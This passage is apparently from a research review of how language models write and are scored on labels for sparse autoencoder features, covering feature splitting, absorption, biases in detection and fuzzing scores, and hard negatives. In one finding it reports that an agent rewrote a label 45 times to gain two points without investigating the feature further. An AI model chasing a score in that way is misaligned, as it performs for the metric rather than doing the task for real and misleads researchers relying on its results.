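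Random sampling is a slow way to reach that number. Suppose that central-bank decisions are as common on the web as in the invented corpus, where 22 of 10,000 passages fit the label, and that 0.25% of pages are in Serbian. Finding 30 Serbian pages about central-bank decisions would take about 5.5 million random pages, and finding 30 in Cyrillic would take about 18 million. Translating 30 passages would be much easier, and Karne needed only 300 sentences to show the gap between scripts. A sensible plan would use a large general corpus to find what activates a feature, then small, deliberately chosen sets to test the limits of the proposed label.

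An easier check is to record where the exemplars came from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the findings about BERT by noting that each set of strongest passages it used came from at least two of the datasets in the Pile. The paper acknowledges that a neuron's strongest activations might still all come from one kind of text, such as ordinary prose. A label based on them would then need either passages from other kinds of text or a qualification about the type of text.

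The right mix also depends on where people will use the label. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) draws its examples from 500,000 samples of the data used to train the SAE. The pipeline used 50 examples to write each label and 200 others to test it, and labelled 16,299 of the 16,384 features (99.5%). This is far better coverage than Paulo and colleagues achieved with general web text. However, a label based only on radiology data can't show whether a feature for fluid around the lungs would also respond to a flooded basement. That may not matter if the model reads only radiology data, but the label would be unreliable if someone used the model on other text.

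## When the feature itself is broad, mixed or one of a family

Better exemplars and a more varied corpus help only if a short phrase can describe where the feature is active. Some features respond to a whole category, so a generic label is right. Others respond to most of a category with odd exceptions, or to several unrelated things. An explainer model can work well on any of these features and still write a label that looks too broad.

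### One feature that becomes several

A small dictionary might have one feature that is active on all 400 financial passages in the invented corpus, while a larger dictionary for the same model has 20 features, each active on a different 20 of them. The label "financial terms" fits the broad feature exactly but has a precision of only 5% for each narrow one.

This is feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a "math" feature may split into "algebra", "geometry" and so on as a dictionary grows. Its real example comes from a search for features that track a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. One dictionary of about 16,000 features had two for the letter L. In their strongest passages, feature 7112 activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 on tokens that start with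 a capital, such as "LIFT". The label "tokens starting with L" is too broad for either feature, but no exemplar contradicts it, so the explainer model has to detect that the first letters in each feature's exemplars are all the same case.

To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a first letter from the best single feature, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. The second feature helped a great deal for L but made little difference for N. They do not think splitting is necessarily a problem, since the separate features are still easy to identify.

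Labels may not become as specific as the finer features in larger dictionaries, though the evidence is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found higher median scores for Gemma 2 9B's dictionary of 131,000 features (0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection) than for its dictionary of 16,000 (0.73 and 0.70). Puri and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that features in the larger one did not inherently match their labels better. They suggest that finer concepts are harder for an explainer model to put into words. The tests may explain some of the disagreement, because Paulo and colleagues used random inactive passages, which barely penalise a label that fits the whole family.

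### A category with holes in it

Feature 6510 in another Gemma Scope dictionary appears to respond to words that start with S, and it detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of what the general one would otherwise detect.

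The cause is the pressure on an SAE to use few features at a time. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for the word "short". The dictionary can rebuild the model's activations at that word in two ways:

*h* ≈ *s* + *w* (two active features)

*h* ≈ (*s* + *w*) (one active feature, whose direction combines both)

A sparse autoencoder can represent "short" with two active features, one for "starts with S" and one for "short", or with a single "short" feature that also includes *s*, the "starts with S" direction. Both are equally accurate, but training favours the second because it needs only one active feature. The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive on "short", or the sum would include *s* twice.

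Chanin and colleagues reproduced this using artificial data with four known features. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only with another that was active on 25%. The SAE's version of the common feature became inactive whenever the rare one was present, so it was active on only 20% of inputs. The natural label for it would still cover the full 25%, so the label's precision would be 80%.

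Chanin and colleagues would call this low recall, because they measure how well a feature detects a concept. If we instead measure how well a label naming the concept predicts when the feature is active, precision and recall swap, so the feature's low recall becomes the label's low precision. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features tend to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features per token, so the obvious label is too broad for them. Dictionaries with many active features per token showed the reverse, so the same label would be too narrow.

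In the real model, only a small part of feature 1085's direction points towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as feature 6510's. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so the two features contribute similar amounts. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" part out of its direction before removing the feature.

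An accurate label for feature 6510 would be something like "words starting with S, except *short*", possibly with many more exceptions. More exemplars can't reveal the exceptions, because the feature is inactive on those words. A contrast set drawn from features with similar directions might also miss "short", since the direction of the feature for "short" probably overlaps little with that of feature 6510.

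Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their counts are probably too low because they include only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates.

The same pressure can also merge a family into one wide feature. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a parent concept such as fruit with children such as apple, banana and pear. Say that *k* children are present at once, each active feature costs λ, and leaving out what is specific to a child adds an error of α². Separate features for the children cost *k*λ, while one shared feature costs λ + *k*α². The shared feature is therefore cheaper when:

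λ > α² × *k* ÷ (*k* − 1)

The threshold is 2α² with two children present and about 1.1α² with ten. Above the threshold, "fruit" is the right label and "apples" would be too narrow. Zhang tested a consequence of this formula for the directions, not the labels, in SAEs for Pythia 160M. The test used families of words from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category. In families held back for the final test, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

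### Dictionaries with parents and children

Some newer SAEs build families into the dictionary. In the design that *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses, each top-level feature has its own small dictionary, whose features contribute only when their parent is active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges features in a tree with the same restriction. So a child can't leave its own parent inactive, as "short" does, but a feature elsewhere in the tree still could.

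Arranging features in a tree should make it easier to judge how broad each one is. The parent's label can name the category, and each child's label has to add what separates that child from its siblings. In Cao and colleagues' trees, the children of one parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average, so there is usually some difference to name. Cao and colleagues did not test whether an explainer model writes better labels when it is shown a feature's relatives.

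The parent-child relation between features also has to be real. In ordinary SAEs, a common test for it is coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. Very common features pass this test too easily. Cao and colleagues describe a feature that is active on about 20% of tokens and has no meaning they could find, yet it perfectly covered most of the non-dense features they could interpret. A labelling pipeline that relied on coverage might look for a category that includes all these supposed children and produce only a meaningless label.

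Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a classifier to find the direction that best predicts the child's activity, then require the directions of both parent and child to align with it. Their main example is feature 1343, which is active mostly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Three features had high coverage with it. The two that respond to particular kinds of time expression met the second condition, but the one that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat" did not.

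### Several meanings in one feature

Feature 1343 is slightly mixed, because it is also weakly active on those political words. The label "expressions of time" describes its strong activations but misses the weak ones. A label that covered both would have to list them or use a phrase such as "words common in news reports", which also fits a huge amount of text on which the feature is presumably inactive. When a feature's meanings are unrelated, even the narrowest category that includes them all can be too broad to be very informative.

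Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" and food features show both responses, although neither clearly combines unrelated meanings. The label for the "buffer" feature listed "buffers" alongside "Buffy", while the label for the food feature described prepositions and articles instead. *SAGE* (2025) says that methods that write a label in one pass have a general weakness in accounting for several distinct patterns. Puri and colleagues looked at 50 random features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer where features and labels matched worst, and found them highly polysemantic.

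The features that matter most in a dictionary may be slightly worse in this respect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked features by dominance, the average share of all activation that comes from a feature. They gave a language model each feature's label and three passages, and asked it to order the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model's average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

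That difference is small, and these scores can't distinguish a mixed feature from a badly labelled one. A label that listed two unrelated meanings could score well, and a vague label for a clear feature would score badly. Zhang and Wang found that asking for longer explanations did not remove the gap, so short labels are probably not the whole cause. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so they needed no labels, and the dominant features were again less often confined to a single concept.

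### Clear outputs, diffuse inputs

Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. That effect takes one phrase to describe, but the feature's detection score is only 0.6. To describe exactly which passages activate it, an explainer model would have to work out much of what Gemma does before predicting the next word.

Paulo and colleagues developed a test for labels that describe such effects. They cut a passage off at the first token that activates the feature, had the model continue it by up to eight tokens, and did so again while artificially strengthening the feature. A scorer model then estimated how probable the label was given each continuation. The score is the average of:

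log *p*(label | strengthened) − log *p*(label | normal)

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than features with high scores. Some vague labels therefore probably come from looking at what activates a feature instead of how it affects the model's output.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses an SAE's weights, without any text, to study separately when a feature is active and what it adds to the model. A different set of weights determines each. Liu and Deng compared the first set with the model's representations of input tokens and the second with its representations of output tokens. They counted a feature as clear on the input or output side if its ten best-matching tokens there were close variants of one another and it strongly favoured a few tokens.

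In Llama 3.1 8B, features with clear inputs were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features with clear outputs were almost absent in the earliest layers and made up over half of the features in the final layer. These shares depend on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern held when they changed the cutoffs. It did not appear in Gemma 2, where both kinds were most common in the early and late layers. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature with a clear output changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparable feature did.

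Two features can also have similar outputs but different inputs. Zhang and Wang found two features in a Pythia 160M dictionary with similar output directions. One is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Strengthening either one made the model more likely to produce "aim" in most test prompts. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. "Determiners" would be too broad a description of either feature's inputs, and a label based only on outputs might be the same for both.

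### When a feature misses text like its own exemplars

A feature can be inactive on text that seems to fit it perfectly, even when no absorbing feature can be identified. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its exemplars. They measured it without labels, so a bad label could not cause a low result.

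For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short exemplars, ten of them among the strongest, and wrote ten new passages. Its instructions were to keep whatever the exemplars had in common and vary only what differed among them. For example, if the exemplars mentioned watermelons in different settings, the new passages would too. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the feature.

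In early trials, Tian and colleagues also put an automatic label in the prompt, which made the new passages *less* likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that a broad label can mislead a model even when the prompt also includes the exemplars.

In a sample from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. A feature can therefore have a high-scoring label and still not respond to everything the label covers.

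The generated passages may have failed to activate a feature because they missed its real pattern. Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a feature's exemplars without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the exemplars, against 83% of genuine exemplars. Most failures therefore did not come from obviously bad writing. The passages could still have missed a pattern too subtle for the raters to notice, and in three of the eight clearest failures, the trigger came so early that the model may have lacked context.

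Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features were active, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. But they had to leave out features that were rare or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own exemplars. This removed 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the larger ones, so the averages describe the simpler and more common features.

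Low sensitivity makes a fair label look too broad. Suppose a feature is active on only half of the passages that share everything its exemplars have in common. A label that states exactly what the exemplars share then has a precision of about 50% on those passages, the same as a label that covers twice as much text as it should. Narrowing would improve the overly broad label, but it would improve the fair one only if somebody found a difference between the passages that activate the feature and those that don't.

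### Telling a poor label from a broad feature

Tian and colleagues' method suggests a way to separate these cases. A researcher has a language model write one set of passages from the exemplars alone and another from the label alone, then measures how often the passages in each set activate the feature.

| Written from the exemplars | Written from the label | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
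| Usually active | Seldom active | The label is too broad or names the wrong thing |
| Seldom active | Seldom active | The feature has gaps, or its pattern lies outside the short passages |
| Usually active | Usually active | The label is not too broad, even if it sounds generic |
| Seldom active | Usually active | The first set missed a pattern that the label states |

For the central-bank feature, passages modelled on good exemplars should activate it about 86% of the time, and varied passages written from the label "financial terms" only about 5%. That gap suggests the label is too broad. If both rates were near 50%, narrowing the label would be worthwhile only if an explainer model, shown active and inactive passages from the exemplar-based set, could name a difference that also separated active from inactive passages in a new set.

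Ten passages per set are too few for this. A feature that is active on 90% of suitable passages would be inactive on three or more out of ten about 7% of the time. With 50 per set, a difference between 85% and 60% is fairly clear. The passages written from the label also need to be varied, because a model asked for "financial terms" might write mostly about interest rates and make the label look better than it is. Real passages that fit the label are a useful check.

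When both rates are low, the next step is to check which other features are active on the failed passages. If the same specific feature keeps appearing, and switching it off removes the general property from the model's output, absorption is the likely cause. The label should then keep the category and name the main exceptions. If no such feature appears, longer passages may restore the missing context. If strengthening the feature being labeled has a clear effect on the output, the label should describe that effect.

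Even when both rates are high, the label could be too narrow or cover only one meaning of a mixed feature. Neither set of passages would reveal this if the exemplars all came from the strongest activations, so the researcher also has to sample active passages from the feature's whole range and check what share fit the label. If many don't fit, the researcher can sort them by subject and label each group separately to see what is missing. Clear but unrelated labels indicate a mixed feature, which needs a list. If one slightly wider label fits all the groups without losing precision, the original was too narrow.

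## How scoring rules reward broad labels

In the invented corpus of 10,000 passages, "financial terms" is a poor label for the feature that is active on 20 of them, but it would get the highest detection score. Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so the expected score is an average of two shares:

Detection score = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

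Suppose that the scorer model applies every label perfectly and that the inactive passages are random. "Financial terms" fits all 20 active passages and 380 of the 9,980 inactive ones, so it scores ½ × (100% + 96.2%), or 98.1%. The central-bank label fits 19 active passages and three inactive ones, so it scores ½ × (95% + 99.97%), or 97.5%. The order reverses if the inactive passages are all financial:

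| Label (invented example) | Random inactive passages | Inactive financial passages | F1 on the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Financial terms" | 98.1% | 50.0% | 0.10 |
| "Central-bank decisions on interest rates" | 97.5% | 97.1% | 0.90 |
| "Federal Reserve rate rises" | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.57 |

(The 97.1% assumes that the central-bank label's three false positives are financial.)

When the inactive passages in the test are drawn at random, missing one active passage lowers a label's score as much as accepting 499 inactive ones, because the corpus has 499 times as many inactive passages as active ones. "Financial terms" accepts 377 more inactive passages than the central-bank label does, but this lowers its score less than the central-bank label's score drops for the one active passage it misses. For a feature that is active on a share *p* of passages, missing one active passage counts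 as much as accepting (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* inactive ones, so the rarer the feature, the more the test favours broad labels.

In a small test, which label scores higher depends a lot on luck. With 20 active and 20 random inactive passages, there is a 46% chance that none of the inactive passages are financial, in which case "financial terms" gets a perfect score and beats the central-bank label. The two labels tie 36% of the time, and the central-bank label scores higher only 18% of the time.

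F1 would also favour the broad label on the same test. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, "financial terms" would have an F1 of 0.981 and the central-bank label 0.974. F1 penalises broad labels only when the test contains active and inactive passages in their natural proportions, or when researchers adjust the score to reflect those proportions. The adjustment needs an accurate estimate of how many inactive passages a label matches, and 100 random passages are too few. If the central-bank label matched none of them, its estimated precision would be 100%, but if it matched one, 16%.

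Labels with vague wording can score well. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature that is active on phrases like "said in an email", which journalists use to attribute a statement. Its label is "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Almost all English prose contains prepositional phrases, but the label still scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, perhaps because the scorer model relied only on the words "speech attribution".

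Some labels don't have this problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* used language models to turn some of its labels into regular expressions (search patterns for text), which made precision and recall easy to measure. About half of these labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest had higher recall than precision, to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it suits features that respond to particular words better than those that respond to topics.

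### The "stop" example and the 2023 score

This bias predates detection scoring. Bills and colleagues graded their labels by simulation. A model read the label and predicted the neuron's activation at every token in a set of passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which a label covering every "stop" got a high score.

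The broad label can score well because of how the test passages were chosen. Some were the passages that activated the neuron most strongly, and the others were random. "Stop" would nearly always follow "don't" or "can't" in the first group and would rarely appear in the second. The test would therefore include hardly any text on which the broad label was wrong, such as a sentence about a bus stop. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* adds that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become rarer and more specific. It also says that measuring precision is extremely expensive when GPT-4 makes the predictions.

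EleutherAI used a similar example when it introduced its detection and fuzzing tests, and acknowledged that these tests also favour recall. The label "the word *stop*" would score very well on both. If 1% of random inactive passages contained the word, the label would lose only half a percentage point on detection. It would lose almost nothing on the original fuzzing test, in which every passage activates the feature. The correct marks would be on "stop" and the wrong ones on other words, so the scorer model could tell them apart without using the text before "stop".

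Oikarinen and colleagues attributed the bias toward broad labels to how rarely units activate. When they added random inputs to correct labels so that each covered twice as many inputs, F1 fell for 99.8% of the units they tested, but balanced accuracy, the average used in detection scoring, fell noticeably for only 54%. Correlation fell for 99.9% of units on an even sample of inputs, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations. In simulations of ideal units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall could detect the change.

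Doubling a correct label's coverage with random additions lowers its detection score by ½ × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of passages on which the feature is active. For a feature active on 0.2% of passages, that is 0.1 points. Halving the label's coverage lowers the score by 25 points, however rare the feature is. The extra coverage of real labels is less random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the random additions with real wider categories. They say this also explains why Huang and colleagues found such modest precision and recall in labels with high simulation scores.

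In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how much of a score can be obtained without any label. The files that OpenAI released for the 2023 project list each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 did not know the order of the passages, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. Even so, identifying the right passages earned a higher score than GPT-4 got by trying to identify the right tokens. A label that gives only the general subject of the strongest passages could therefore score well.

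Chen found a similar weakness in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. Most active passages had been cropped so that the strongest token was in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models given the labels. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the few passages on which this rule was wrong gave no sign that the language models had used it. A score of 0.84 alone is therefore not evidence of a good label, though the result doesn't show that vague labels benefited. A useful check is to score the same passages with labels from other features and see how far the score drops.

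### Labels that fit many features

Detection scoring tests one feature at a time, so it can give the same label a high score for many different features. If a dictionary splits the 400 financial passages among 20 features, each active on 20 passages, "financial terms" scores 98.1% for every feature.

McCann measures this kind of ambiguity in bits. Identifying one feature out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, and a label that *n* features share leaves log₂ *n* bits unresolved. The table gives the averages over all 722 features in McCann's collection and the figures for "plural nouns", the label that 101 of those features share.

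| | All features | "Plural nouns" |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to identify a feature | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Bits the label supplies | 6.65 | 2.84 |
| Bits left unresolved | 2.85 | 6.66 |

Labels supply 70% of the information on average, but much less for features with the most common labels. The ten most common labels cover 38.9% of the features, although more than half of the distinct labels apply to only one feature each.

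McCann also offers a proof that detection scoring cannot reveal shared labels. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, they get the same detection score, because the score depends only on the label and on which passages are active. The proof is correct, but its assumption is very strong. No description of the passages could distinguish two features that are active on exactly the same ones. McCann acknowledges this and expects features with the same label to have similar activity in practice, but did not measure whether they do.

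When features with the same label differ, a detection test can expose the label if it is broad enough. Suppose two features are labeled "plural nouns", but one is active only in algebra and the other only in scientific writing. Most English passages contain a plural noun, so a scorer model applying the label literally would accept most of the random passages where the feature is inactive, and would score not much above 50% for both features. Labels of intermediate breadth are harder to catch. "Financial terms" is broad enough for 20 features to share, but such terms are too rare in random text for the label to lose many points.

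McCann proposes a discrimination score to address this. For each feature, the researcher finds the features whose activity overlaps with it most, then forms pairs of passages. One passage in each pair activates the original feature but not the similar one, and the other does the reverse. A model reads the label and rates how likely each passage is to activate the original feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher rating to the passage that does activate it. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. In the example with 20 financial features, "financial terms" would score about 0.5 for each, while the central-bank label would score close to 1 for the feature it describes.

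McCann estimates that scoring with eight similar features and four pairs for each takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. This seems to assume that a detection score takes a single call to the model. Paulo and colleagues' test takes 40 calls with five passages each, so 64 calls with one passage each would not take far more compute.

McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. Rewording a label can avoid this penalty without making the label more informative, because "nouns in the plural" would count as a different label. The penalty also depends on how many features the researcher happens to have labelled.

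McCann did not try either score on real labels, and the collection is not typical of automatic labelling. People wrote the labels, and 13 of the 15 most common ones concern singular or plural forms, so a random sample of features would probably share labels less often. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 appear in more than one layer, where the features may be stages of the same computation. But McCann counted only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. Automatic labels are often longer than the three-word average in this collection, so they might match exactly less often and still be just as ambiguous. McCann's feature counts are also slightly inconsistent. The 470 features from one model and 277 from the other add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate McCann mentions doesn't bring the total down to 722.

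### Expert labels that score badly

A scoring rule can also disadvantage careful labels because they are harder for the scorer model to apply. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) compared labels from EleutherAI's Delphi library with labels written by interpretability researchers.

They began by reviewing Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B. The criteria included covering most of the feature's activity, having clear limits and being easy to read. They judged 19 labels (38%) to be faulty:

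- Seven had the wrong sensitivity, which in their terms means too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature that seemed to be mainly about the model's output.
- Two were factually wrong. One of these described "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word label that they replaced with 14 words.

By this count, breadth was a problem for only 14% of the labels. However, the judgments are subjective and cover a single layer of one model.

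Delphi's labels for 27 features were then compared with two alternative sets. Experts wrote one set, trying their own sentences on the model and testing the effect of strengthening a feature. An agent with similar tools produced the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic labels and scored all three sets.

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
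| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne interpret the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. Splitting, absorption and mixed meanings leave many features without a clean description, so a better method can't raise the score much. In support, they report that the best available score, averaged over the three tests, fell as features became more diffuse, from 91.6% for features whose most common token accounts for at least half of the total activation to 76.7% for those where it accounts for less than a tenth. But they also say that qualified labels score lower because the scorer model has trouble applying the qualifications.

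A limit set by the features could explain why Delphi and the agent got similar scores, and why both did worse on diffuse features. It doesn't explain why the experts did so much worse than Delphi on the same features. Even on the five most concentrated features, Delphi averaged 89.5% and the experts 70.0%.

One of these comparisons strongly suggests that the scorer model misapplied the experts' label. Delphi's label for the feature was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. It scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts' label, so the experts' label should have had at least as high a recall. Its precision could have been lower only because of inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date", and these phrases are far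 too rare in ordinary text to explain a 38-point gap. This reasoning assumes that both labels were given the same kind of test.

The scores on similarity in meaning fit this explanation. That test doesn't require the scorer model to follow the label's conditions, and the experts' labels scored only 1.6 points below Delphi's.

Other cases are less clear. The experts wrote that one feature anticipates a next token related to applications. Their label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The experts' label may well be correct, but detection is the wrong test for it because the scorer model would have to guess what Gemma was about to predict. Another expert label, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5%. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so the scorer model was often accepting the wrong passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that manual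 testing supported the label, but the score alone can't show whether the label or the scorer model was wrong.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a measure of feature quality that needs no label and would help distinguish the two explanations. A language model reads five passages, one of which does not activate the feature, and tries to identify the odd one out. If the model succeeds but the label scores badly, the feature is coherent and the problem is the label or the scorer model. If the model also fails, the feature may have no clear pattern. Parkhamchuk and Payne did not run this test on their 27 features. The agent framework *Multi-shot AutoInterp* is based on another hypothesis, that some features seem impossible to explain only because people and models get a single attempt.

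In the "so far" example, Delphi's label is the narrower of the two, so the example doesn't show a broad label beating a narrow one. The scorer model seems to reward simplicity rather than breadth. This still tends to favour broad labels, because making a label more precise usually means adding conditions and exceptions. An accurate label such as "words starting with S, except *short*" might score lower than "words starting with S", even on a test that includes "short".

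Very broad labels can still score badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that "function words in narrative text" scored 39% on detection and 68% on fuzzing for one feature, while "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% and 99% for another. Almost any story contains function words such as "the" and "of", so even random passages where the feature is inactive can match the first label and lower its score.

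Selecting labels by score strengthens whatever preference the scorer model has. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because labels like that scored better. In one run, the agent rewrote a label 45 times trying to gain two points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both Delphi and the full agent.

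### Hard negatives in grading

Hard negatives can be shown to the explainer model as it writes a label, and they are also useful for grading the label. In the invented example, the central-bank label scores higher than "financial terms" once slightly more than 5% of the inactive test passages are financial. Random sampling gives 3.8% on average, so even a few hard negatives can change which label scores higher.

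In 2024, EleutherAI tested its labels on the ten strongest passages from each of a feature's ten nearest neighbours. Detection scores fell from over 80% to roughly chance, and rose again when the passages came from less similar features. EleutherAI concluded that its labels were not precise enough to distinguish similar contexts, but it had not removed passages that also activated the original feature. Such passages would lower the score of even a perfect label. If half of the supposedly inactive passages were really active, a perfect label would score 75%. Nearly all of them would have to be active for this error alone to lower the score to 50%, so imprecise labels probably account for part of the drop.

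*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this error by using only passages on which the original feature is inactive. It reports AUROC, the probability that the scorer model rates a random active passage above a random inactive one. Chance is 0.5. If the scorer model answers only yes or no, AUROC equals the detection score. The table shows averages for 100 randomly chosen features per model. Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them.

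| Model under study | Random inactive passages | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Scores fell for every model, from an average of 0.79 to 0.68. Since chance is 0.5, the labels lost about 40% of their advantage over chance. Borderline passages are harder to judge even with a good label, so poor labels don't explain all of this loss. The drop was smaller than EleutherAI's, perhaps because these dictionaries have only about 3,000 to 16,000 features, and the most similar feature in a small dictionary may not be very similar.

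Hard negatives also changed some comparisons. With random inactive passages, Gemma 2 9B's labels seemed clearly better than GPT-2's, but with hard negatives the two were practically equal. When Mistral and Qwen swapped roles, so that Mistral wrote the labels and Qwen scored them, the average fell to 0.76 for random passages but stayed at 0.68 for hard negatives. Small differences between pipelines on random passages may therefore be weak evidence of how well their labels handle near misses.

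Hard negatives cannot replace random passages. If all the inactive test passages were financial, the absurd label "central-bank decisions or recipes" would score as well as the central-bank label, because the test would contain no recipes. Hard negatives can also give too low a score to a label that is rightly broad. Suppose a second feature is active on 380 of the 400 financial passages. "Financial terms" is a good label for it, with an F1 of 0.97, but the label would also match all 20 inactive financial passages and score 50%, the same as it scores for the original feature, for which it is 20 times too broad. With random inactive passages, the label would score 99.9% for the second feature and 98.1% for the original, so that test barely distinguishes the two cases either.

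Another test has a language model write passages from the label and checks whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer model with activation-based rewards, reports that passages written from a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions did not activate the feature at all. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such tests favour labels that are too narrow, because the tests contain no examples of what a label leaves out. The label "Federal Reserve rate rises" would get a perfect score even if it described only part of what activates the feature.

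Researchers can measure precision more directly by collecting real passages that fit a label and counting how many activate the feature. For "financial terms", 5% would activate the original feature and 95% the second one, so 30 passages would be enough to tell the two features apart. To find 30, a scorer model would have to read about 750 random passages, nearly four times as many as in Paulo and colleagues' detection test. Passages that fit the central-bank label are much rarer, so finding 30 would mean reading about 13,600 unless a quick search narrowed them down first. The amount of reading is therefore manageable for the broad labels that detection scoring tends to favour, but much larger for narrow ones.

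## Explainers that read the feature's vector or test their own labels

An explainer model that reads exemplars has to infer what a feature responds to from a few dozen passages. Since 2024, researchers have tried giving it other evidence. Some insert the feature's direction, the vector the SAE learned for it, into a language model and ask the model what the vector means. Others have a model write passages that fit a proposed label, then measure whether they activate the feature. Writing passages that fit a narrow label takes far less work than finding them in a corpus.

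### Asking a model what a vector means

In self-explanation, the model under study explains its own features. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B what the word "X" means. At an early layer, they replaced the model's activations at "X" with the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, and the model then wrote a definition. The method needs no exemplars and no larger model.

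The model gave contradictory definitions when the insertion was too weak and generic ones when it was too strong. One generic definition was "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", which would fit almost any feature. Better exemplars couldn't have prevented this, because the model wasn't given any.

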